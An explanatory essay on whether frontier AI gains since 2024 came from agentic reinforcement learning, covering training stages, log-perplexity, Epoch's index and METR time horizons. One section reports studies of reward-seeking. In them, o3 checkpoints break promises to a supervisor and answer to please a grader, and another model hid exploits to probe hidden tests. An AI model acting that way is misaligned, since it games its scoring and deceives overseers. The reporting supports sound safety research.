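# Whether frontier AI progress since 2024 has depended on agentic reinforcement learning

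## How frontier models are trained and how their capability is measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Frontier models are the strongest of these models at any given time. Since 2024 they have moved from answering questions in a chat window to repairing software, running research code and operating desktop computers. Over the same period, developers gave a much larger role in training to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. Developers first applied RL to problems that a model answers in one reply. They then extended it to agentic RL, which trains the model on long tasks with tools, where it acts, receives the result and acts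 again.

It is hard to tell how much of the progress since 2024 came from agentic reinforcement learning, because developers also improved the earlier stages of training and let models reason for longer before answering. Most tests measure only the combined result.

### The stages of training

One subject, leap years, can serve as the example for every stage.

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text and code. When it reaches a line in a calendar program that begins "if year % 4 ==", for example, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "0" gets a higher probability next time. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *LLM Training Demystified*, a blog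 guide on tw93.fun. The resulting model, called the base model, encodes a great deal of knowledge and can continue a program or an essay, but it does not reliably answer questions.

Mid-training uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on material that developers want the model to absorb late in the process, such as worked solutions or records of agents at work. For example, a record might be the log of an earlier model fixing a leap-year bug, with its commands, the error messages and the final edit. The new model learns to predict this log token by token and isn't scored on whether it can fix bugs. If the earlier model learned skills through agentic RL, the new model can pick up some of them before its own RL begins. This makes it harder to determine how much of the new model's capability depends on agentic RL.

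Post-training is all the training done after the base model is finished. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples. For instance, an engineer might write a good reply to "Why does my program think 2100 is a leap year?", explaining that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, and the model learns to write similar replies.

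In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers. For example, the model writes two explanations of the century rule, and a rater picks the clearer one. Many such choices are used to train a second model to predict what raters will like, and its predictions then serve as the score. According to a guide on tw93.fun, people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This comparison measured only how people rated the answers, and the same guide warns that raters tend to mistake longer and more elaborate replies for more competent ones.

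Single-turn reasoning RL replaces the rater with a check of the answer. For example, the model might be asked how many leap years fall between 1901 and 2100. It writes out a chain of thought and then a number, which a program compares with the correct answer, 49. An attempt that just divides 200 by 4 gets 50 and receives no reward. To train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek sampled several replies to the same prompt and scored each one relative to the rest of the group. The model receives no outside input while it reasons and is scored only after its reply is complete.

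Agentic RL puts the model in an environment, which is a software setting with a test that scores the outcome. For example, the model might receive a calendar library and a bug report about the year 2100. It runs the existing tests, reads the failure, opens a file, edits the rule and runs the tests again. It finds that its edit broke the handling of the year 2000 and fixes that too. A hidden set of tests scores the result only at the end, so training has to use a single score to reinforce or discourage the whole trajectory, which is the full record of reasoning, actions and responses.

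In practice, developers do not follow this order strictly. DeepSeek-R1 went through a small amount of SFT, then RL on mathematics, code and logic, then more SFT on successful attempts from that RL, and finally training on preferences for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek also tried going straight from the base model to RL with R1-Zero. This worked, but the model repeated itself and mixed languages, so DeepSeek started R1 with SFT.

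People who know the process well disagree about where the capability comes from. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that later methods mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining creates. The view in tw93.fun is close to the opposite, that what separates frontier models in 2026 lies increasingly in the work after pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, lets the model apply it. All three are informed judgements rather than measurements, and none separates agentic RL from the rest of post-training.

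The table shows when each kind of RL became prominent. The July 2026 dates come from *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of language models. By mid-November, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about new models, was comparing the last two entries in the table.

| Period | Models |
|---|---|
| RLHF | InstructGPT (January 2022), ChatGPT (November 2022) |
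| Single-turn reasoning RL | OpenAI o1 (preview September 2024, full release December 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) |
| Agentic RL | OpenAI's deep research (February 2025), o3 (April 2025), codex-1 (May 2025) |
| Frontier models of late 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026); Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |

### Distillation and inference compute

Two further practices blur the line between one kind of training and another.

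Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek trained R1 with RL, then fine-tuned smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on R1's written reasoning. The smaller models improved markedly, although DeepSeek applied no RL to them. A developer can also fine-tune a model on trajectories from an agent trained with RL, so a model may have benefited from agentic RL even if its own training included none.

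Inference compute is the computing a model uses when it answers. It grows with the length of the reasoning and the number of attempts, and using more of it can raise scores without further training. In a small test, Kaliaperumal gave a 1.5-billion-parameter open model 100 grade-school mathematics problems. With a single answer per problem, the model got 58 right. Taking four answers and keeping the most common one gave 62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least one of the sampled answers was right on 79 problems, so sampling produced many correct solutions that the vote did not select.

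Frontier models rely heavily on written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without a chain of thought, across 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 reached 50% reliability only on questions that take a person about three minutes. With reasoning and tools, frontier models of the same period completed software tasks that take people hours, but the tasks differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Reasoning RL teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought, so its benefits come with more computation at run time. If a comparison lets the newer model think for longer, some of the improvement it attributes to training comes from that extra computation.

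### Log-perplexity

Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not train on. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model reads "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.1, then gives "like" 0.5, then gives "chocolate" 0.02. (The numbers are made up.) Take the negative natural logarithm of each and average:

- "really": −ln 0.1 = 2.303
- "like": −ln 0.5 = 0.693
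- "chocolate": −ln 0.02 = 3.912

The sum is 6.908, and a third of that is 2.303. This is the log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy or pretraining loss, and lower is better. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, which is 10 here. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and the other probabilities stay the same, the log-perplexity falls to 2.072.

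Log-perplexity is especially useful for the question of agentic RL because developers measure it on the base model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written on behalf of Anthropic, points out that it does not depend on the RL that follows. If log-perplexity falls from one model to the next, the newer model's own RL therefore cannot have caused that progress. This inference is somewhat weaker if the developer measures after mid-training, because the result may also reflect the effect of agent records.

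Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) objects that a measure confined to pretraining leaves out at least half of what matters, and that scores vary with the data and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 in a three-token sentence whose negative log probabilities sum to 6.908, an average of 2.303 per token. If a second tokenizer cuts the word into "choc" and "olate", and the model gives those pieces probabilities of 0.02 and 1, the sum stays the same but the average over four tokens drops to 1.727, even though the model predicts the sentence exactly as well as before. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, normalises the figures to remove this effect. He also notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could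 still be arbitrarily capable.

Results also depend on the choice of test text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) notes that OpenAI used text from its own codebase for the figures it published on 13 of its models in November 2026. A base model with more code in its training mix could improve faster on such text than on prose. Ivanov's results for open models reduce this concern, since log-perplexities on code, web text and miscellaneous data moved closely together.

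### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, measure the finished model directly, but they become less useful as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and o1 91.8%, by which point the exam could no longer separate strong models. On SWE-bench Verified, where models must resolve real problem reports from software projects, the best score in Kaliaperumal's series rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026.

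The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure models on one continuous scale, even though each test stays useful for only a couple of years. The index gives each model a number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how steeply scores rise with capability. A logistic curve, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Epoch AI chooses all the numbers together so that expected scores match actual ones as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable ECI scores if other models' results link their tests. The units are arbitrary, and refitting with new results can shift earlier ECI scores, so comparisons are safest within one edition of the index.

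Small differences in score on the Epoch Capabilities Index are weak evidence that one model is more capable than another, because the uncertainty ranges can overlap. One Epoch AI table lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. The ranges can also be lopsided. A later table lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, with a range that extends about 3 points below the score and 9 above, probably because few benchmarks were still hard enough to establish an upper limit on its capability.

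A more serious limitation here is that an ECI score combines the effects of the base model, all of the post-training and the inference compute. The GPT-5.2 entry is for "xhigh", the highest reasoning effort setting, and readers can't tell from the score alone how the same model would perform with less reasoning. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

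### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks: 66 tiny ones of 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software and reasoning tasks of a minute to about 30 hours, and 7 machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom GPU code takes eight hours.

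For most tasks METR paid professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of their successful times, collecting more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours in all. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a logistic curve, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the model's 50% horizon and β the steepness. When t equals h, p is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability were roughly five times shorter, so one would expect that model to succeed four times in five on ten-minute tasks and, by the symmetry of the curve, about one time in five on tasks of four hours.

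The horizon measures task difficulty, although people often take it for the length of time a model can work unsupervised. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

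The estimates become less certain as models improve. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Errors in the human times may also inflate the figures for the best models; one correction by METR (2026) would cut their horizons by around 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The next month, METR (2026) could not establish an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's capability using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The long historical trend also combines results from two versions of the task suite, since METR (2026) did not re-run its pre-2023 models when it enlarged the suite in January 2026.

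The type of task matters more here than the error bars. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program scores them. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), observes that anything a program can grade can also become an RL environment, and that developers train heavily on such material. The horizon therefore measures progress on tasks similar to those used in agentic RL, and probably shows the benefits of that training at their largest. Horizons can differ greatly between domains, and the same author puts those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software.

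*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, the models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

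### What "depended on" can mean

The claim that progress depended on agentic RL can mean that it produced a large share of the gain, that developers could not have made the same progress without it, or that they will need it from now on.

The share of progress attributed to agentic RL depends on the order in which improvements are counted, because the training stages interact. Suppose an old base model scores 10 on a test and a new one scores 20, and agentic RL raises the old one to 30 and the new one to 60. The total gain, from the old base model without agentic RL to the new one with it, is 50 points. Agentic RL accounts for 20 of those points if it is counted first, and 40 if it is counted after the switch to the new base model. Both answers are correct, so any estimate of the share depends on a choice of this kind, even if the choice is unstated.

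Whether developers could have managed without agentic RL depends on how well the alternatives would have worked. If SFT on good trajectories would have taken the new base model to 55, then agentic RL was barely necessary, even if it did in fact add 40 points. But if those trajectories came from another model that had itself been trained with agentic RL, the new model would still depend on agentic RL indirectly, through distillation.

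Neither determines whether future progress will need the method. A method can produce most of the gains for two years and then run out of good tasks, or it can contribute modestly and become necessary only when other sources of improvement stop producing gains.

The available evidence is better for some of these questions than for others. Published losses and statistical estimates mostly separate pretraining from everything after it, so they help estimate the share of progress due to post-training as a whole, but only loosely the share due to agentic RL. Testing whether another route would have worked requires experiments that add or remove a single stage, which academic groups can rarely afford at frontier scale. Predictions about whether agentic RL will be needed in future can't be tested yet, and rest on extending trends and on arguments about what imitation and single-reply training can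 teach.

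## Whether training a model to reason in a single reply trains an agent

Single-turn reasoning RL came before agentic RL, and the two share most of their methods. If reasoning RL already trains an agent, nearly all the gains from RL on checkable tasks since reasoning RL began can be attributed to agent training. Otherwise, only the gains that agentic RL added beyond those from reasoning RL can be.

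### How reasoning RL updates the model

The group-based scoring that DeepSeek used for R1 is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a lecture on these methods, the model makes 16 to 64 attempts per problem, and each one scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An attempt's advantage A is its score r minus the group's mean score μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ:

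A = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at counting the leap years between 1901 and 2100. Four arrive at 49, the right answer, and twelve don't. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433, so the advantages are:

- correct attempts: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- wrong attempts: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training raises the probability of the tokens in the four correct attempts and lowers it for those in the other twelve, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. The size of the change depends on how hard the model finds the problem. If fifteen attempts succeed, each has an advantage of only 0.26, while the one failure has an advantage of −3.87. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* explains that this is why the developers of Kimi 1.5, a reasoning model from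 the same month as R1, scheduled problems by difficulty and filtered them during training.

GRPO does not identify which part of an attempt earned the score, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. If one of the four correct attempts counted 2100 as a leap year and later removed it, the update would reinforce both the mistake and the correction.

Much of this averages out over many attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model called Beam, gives the rule that in each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to the share of attempts that contain it, multiplied by their average advantage. In the leap-year group, suppose five attempts check the rule for century years, including all four correct ones. Their average advantage is 1.27, and multiplying by 5/16 gives a push of 0.40. Now suppose eight attempts begin by restating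 the question, two of them correct and six wrong. Their average advantage is zero, so restating the question gets no net push.

The same arithmetic can spread a habit that occurs alongside success without contributing to it. If the attempts that check the century rule also happen to use headings, headings become more common too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives this for a small artificial case where every quantity can be computed exactly. In that case, the change in a trait's average level at each step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability.

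### What an environment adds

If the model instead gets the calendar library and the bug report about 2100, and makes sixteen attempts at the repair, the scores and advantages can be the same as before, but each attempt is a long exchange with the software.

An agent's trajectory mixes tokens written by the model with tokens returned by the environment. Suppose the model writes 6,000 tokens over 40 actions, and the files and test results add another 14,000. Developers normally leave those 14,000 out of the update because the model did not choose them, and reinforcing them would train it to predict the error messages that happened to appear in successful attempts. They still affect what the model learns, because it reads them before choosing later actions.

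The model's actions also change the environment. An edit at step 12 changes what the tests print at step 13, and a deleted file stays gone for the rest of the attempt unless the model can restore it. By step 20, the sixteen attempts may have produced sixteen different versions of the library. GRPO can compare the attempts only because they started from the same point.

This makes credit assignment harder. All 40 actions in a successful attempt receive +1.73, including the edit that broke the handling of the year 2000. If one bad action makes an attempt fail, the update also discourages the 39 sensible ones. Developers can add smaller rewards for partial progress, such as for each test that starts to pass, but a model can learn to exploit these too.

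Training an agent requires very little change to the algorithm. A developer can take the GRPO code for single replies, insert the environment's responses between the model's actions, and mask those responses in the update so that the model trains only on its own output.

### One decision or many

The two kinds of training look much further apart when described formally. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 500 works, describes both using the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice, which has states, actions, rules for how an action leads to the next state, and rewards. The survey treats the training of single replies as a "degenerate" case with exactly one step, and agentic RL as a partially observable process, in which the model receives only some information about the true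 state.

| | Single reply | Agentic task |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt, s₀ | A changing state sₜ, of which the model receives an observation oₜ |
| Action | One complete text | Text, or an operation such as a search or an edit |
| What follows | The episode ends, with certainty | A new state, with probabilities that depend on sₜ and the action aₜ |
| Reward | One score, r(a) | A score on completion, sometimes with smaller ones for progress |
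| Quantity to maximise | Expected value of r(a) | Expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) |

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a repair that succeeds on the tenth action is worth 0.91, and one that succeeds on the fortieth is worth 0.68, so training favors finishing sooner.

Single-turn reasoning RL falls on the one-step side of the distinction Zhang and colleagues draw. They label that side "preference-based" fine-tuning, which suggests chatbots trained on human ratings, but they also include rewards from a rule-based check of the answer and cite DeepSeek-R1 for these. They draw the boundary less clearly elsewhere in their survey, where they count reasoning among an agent's capabilities and mathematics among the areas where researchers apply agentic RL.

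One can object that a reply is a series of actions rather than one, because the model chooses one token at a time and each choice changes the text on which the next depends. On this view, a 3,000-token chain of thought is 3,000 steps with a reward at the end.

Mathematically, the objection is right. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

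log π(reply) = log π(token 1) + log π(token 2 | token 1) + …

REINFORCE, the basic method from which GRPO descends, multiplies the gradient of the reply's log-probability by the reward minus a baseline. Applying it to the whole reply or to each token in turn gives the same update, because the tokens' log-probabilities add up to the reply's. The same reply can therefore be treated as one step or as 3,000, so the number of steps can't be what separates an agent from a model that answers questions.

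They do differ in where the next state comes from. In a single reply, the next state is the old text plus the token the model just chose. If the model writes "I ran the tests and they all pass", that sentence is now in its context, but no test has run. In the calendar library example, the test program runs, and its output can contradict what the model expected.

A long chain of thought provides a kind of feedback. A model that counts the leap years century by century may get a total that conflicts with its earlier estimate, which it could not have known before doing the sum. But that feedback comes from calculation, so however long the model reasons, it can't discover that the library stores years as text unless the prompt contains that fact.

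### The case that reasoning RL already trains an agent

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy steps from examples, while reasoning RL rewards only the result, so the model has to find steps that lead there. DeepSeek's R1-Zero developed chain-of-thought reasoning without any supervised fine-tuning first. A model that plans, tries an approach, detects that it is failing and switches to another is doing much of what an agent does, even within a single reply.

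However, rewarding results is not enough to give a model a goal. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post about which habits of thought RL favours, points out that a model could in principle earn high rewards by memorising a good action for every training task, without representing the idea of reward. A model that changed its behaviour when its beliefs about what the scorer rewards changed would be better evidence of a goal.

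Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, worked with OpenAI to look for reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores it, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one whose goal is to help the user, as long as the grader rewards helpful work.

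They therefore gave models false beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The grader gap is the difference between the copies:

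gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If one copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, for example, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Telling the model only about the grader would not have worked, because a helpful model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that changes in very rare or very common habits would still show up.

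They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from a single RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The documents described conflicts between pairs of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies to cover six pairs, three features of coding style and two directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

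Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but the task turned out to require it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
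| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it had read any documents, so the large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected a grader to reward. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

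*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, includes an example that requires no tools. A user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model returns 4.

The main gap in this evidence about single-reply training is the mix of tasks in the o3 run. Højmark and colleagues call the run "capabilities-focused", but in describing the experiment they do not say how much of it was single-reply problems and how much was tasks with tools. The released o3 can use tools while it reasons. In one transcript the model writes that its responses usually get graded on whether it calls a "done" function and passes the tests. That sounds like agentic training, but the model had already been given fictional documents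 about graders. The rise in reward-seeking could have come from either kind of RL or from both.

The evaluations are also inconclusive. The increase was clear on short Python problems that the model answers in one reply, and on the promise-breaking task, where it acts in several steps. The increase was smaller and less consistent on programming exercises in a realistic agentic setting and on coding tasks combined with a moral dilemma.

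The finding also comes from only one run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its RL, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment before their documents worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents didn't work on that model. Still, the failed replication counts against the idea that any RL with checkable answers makes a model seek reward.

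### The case that it does not

A model trained only on single replies doesn't have to gather information, because everything it can learn about the problem is in the prompt or its parameters. An agent often has to use some of its actions to gather information, and has to judge when it has enough. It can also misuse this skill. METR found, as Højmark and colleagues recount, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Single-reply training gives a model no chance to practise this, because there are no intermediate submissions.

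Mistakes also do less harm in a chain of thought. A model can write down a wrong equation, notice it and start again, wasting only some tokens. When acting on a computer, it might overwrite the only copy of a file or email the wrong person. Training on single replies rewards trying things freely and does not teach a model to check before it takes an action it can't undo.

Finally, a mathematics problem ends when the model answers it. The model does not need to pursue a result outside its own text, as a model repairing a software library does when it keeps working toward functioning software as circumstances change. This difference matters to researchers who want to build AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own, because they would like to keep reasoning RL and give up agentic RL.

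This last argument is weaker than the other two, because even in a single reply the model can aim at something outside the reply, namely the grader. The checkpoint that answered 4 when asked for an odd number was aiming at the grader. If single-reply training alone can produce this behaviour, it can produce at least one kind of goal, though an unwelcome one. The o3 experiments make this plausible but don't show it. The arguments about information and lasting effects don't depend on whether it is true, and they are better reasons for distinguishing the two kinds of training.

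### Whether variety matters more than interaction

Newer research attributes goal-like behaviour to the variety of the training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

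The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. Say that a model seeks reward in a fraction p of its attempts. Those attempts earn S on average, and the others earn L, so the expected reward is

p × S + (1 − p) × L

Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1% of attempts (p), and the average reward is 0.6 with it (S) and 0.4 without it (L). RL favours reward-seeking because S is higher, but reward-seeking grows slowly at first because it is so rare. If there is only one environment, the model may meanwhile learn tricks specific to it that raise L above 0.6, which removes the advantage. With a thousand environments, the model needs a thousand sets of tricks. If the habit of asking "what will the grader check?" carries over between environments, every environment strengthens it, and reward-seeking can become dominant before the model has learned enough tricks to remove its advantage.

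In this model, reward-seeking dominates by the end of training if the number of environments is above a critical value. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher that value is, and the relation is nearly linear on a log-log plot. The result depends on reward-seeking helping from the beginning and transferring at least as well as ordinary skill does. The post describes several of its simplifications as unrealistic, including the sharp division of attempts into those that seek reward and those that don't. A reader commented that arithmetic also generalises widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training might mostly strengthen honest general skills of that kind.

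Neither the prediction nor the toy model involves tools or multiple steps. The Oakland University lecture describes reasoning RL on more than 100,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, which is already a varied set. Agentic environments probably add variety, because each has its own software and scoring method. If the framework is right, though, a developer could get reward-seeking from single-reply training that is varied enough, and might avoid it in agentic training on a narrow set of tasks.

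### Five cases and two definitions

A wide definition of agent training covers any RL that rewards the outcome of a series of choices by the model, including its choice of each token. A narrow definition also requires that something outside the model respond before the outcome is scored, and that the model be able to act on that response. The narrow definition is close to Zhang and colleagues' definition, and it is what people usually mean by agentic RL. The table applies both definitions to five kinds of training, one of them in two versions.

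| Training task | What comes back before the score | What the model can change | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in the style of o1 | Nothing | Its own text | Yes | No |
| Reasoning with a search tool | Search results | Its own text and the information it has | Yes | Yes |
| Proof writing, where a checker scores only the final proof | Nothing | Its own text | Yes | No |
| Proof writing, where a checker returns errors between drafts | Error messages | The draft | Yes | Yes |
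| Coding in a whole repository | File contents, test results | The software | Yes | Yes |
| Computer use | A new screen after each action | Files, accounts, messages to other people | Yes | Yes |

The same theorem and proof-checking program can be used for either single-reply or agentic training. The training is agentic if the model can read the checker's error messages and try again, so the subject matter doesn't determine which kind it is.

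Search barely meets the narrow definition of agentic. The model receives new information, but its actions don't change the documents it searches. A stricter definition that required lasting changes would exclude search but still include repository coding and computer use.

*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) examines what search agents learn from RL. Each agent, based on the open model Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.2, shared control of a task with its pre-RL version. Selvendran divided the work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. He tested all sixteen ways of assigning the roles to the two versions, then calculated each role's average contribution to the total gain, which was as high as 32 percentage points in exact-match accuracy.

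Writing better queries, the most tool-specific of the four skills, never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that gave well-formatted answers before RL, more of the gain came from extracting the answer. In smaller base models, more came from reasoning and the decision to search, in combination. So much of the gain from training that is agentic by the narrow definition can come from skills that single-reply training might also improve. However, deciding when to stop searching is an agentic skill, and the split could be very different for repairing software, because these were question-answering tasks with one tool.

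People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether progress has depended mainly on training agents, because they define agent training differently. Suppose post-training adds 30 points to a model's benchmark score: 6 from supervised fine-tuning, 14 from single-turn reasoning RL and 10 from agentic RL. Agent training accounts for 24 of those points (80%) under the wide definition, which includes single-turn reasoning RL, but only 10 (a third) under the narrow one.

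The starting date also depends on the definition. Under the wide definition, the gains from o1 in late 2024 are early evidence for agent training. Under the narrow one, they are evidence that a large improvement was possible without it, and the clearest cases of agent training begin with deep research and o3 in the first half of 2025.

The broader question is also easier to answer from the available evidence. Comparing a base model with the finished product comes fairly close to answering it, since we would then only need to subtract the effects of supervised fine-tuning and any RL on human ratings.

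## When capability growth sped up, and at which companies

The first public reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and the first clear cases of agentic RL followed in the first half of 2025. AI tools that could do much of a researcher's work came later. If one of these changes caused a lasting acceleration, scores should have started rising faster with the first models that benefited from it.

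### The break of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI grew by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025, when its data end. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024.

To date the break in the ECI, Epoch AI took 149 models and kept the 17 that had set a new record on release. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the break. One can write this as

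y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k)

where y is the record score, t the date and k the date of the break. The last term is zero until the break, so the slope is b before it and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of k, found the best a, b and c for each, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors, which was 8 April 2024.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. The bent line still scored better on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, it did so in 90% of samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The size and date of the speed-up are much less certain. The 90% interval for the size is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and for the date it is 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, which would have no break.

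OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, five months after the best-fitting date and more than three weeks after the end of the interval. OpenAI must have begun training them with RL earlier, but training an unreleased model doesn't raise the scores of models already on the market. Taken literally, the dates are evidence against reasoning RL as the cause of the speedup.

However, the method probably puts the break too early, because it requires the two lines to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning, and got slopes of 14 and 6 points a year, respectively. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, the two cross in early February 2024. A jump in September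 2024 could therefore look like a bend several months earlier.

The April estimate also seems to include a misdated score. Its data list only one Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024. The newer data list two versions, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. Epoch AI apparently gave the September version's score the May date, which would place one of the 17 records four months too early, just after the fitted break.

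Some of the acceleration came before reasoning models, though. GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus then passed it by less than a point, and in June 2024, within four months, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added more than three points. Part of the acceleration may just reflect the unusually flat year before it.

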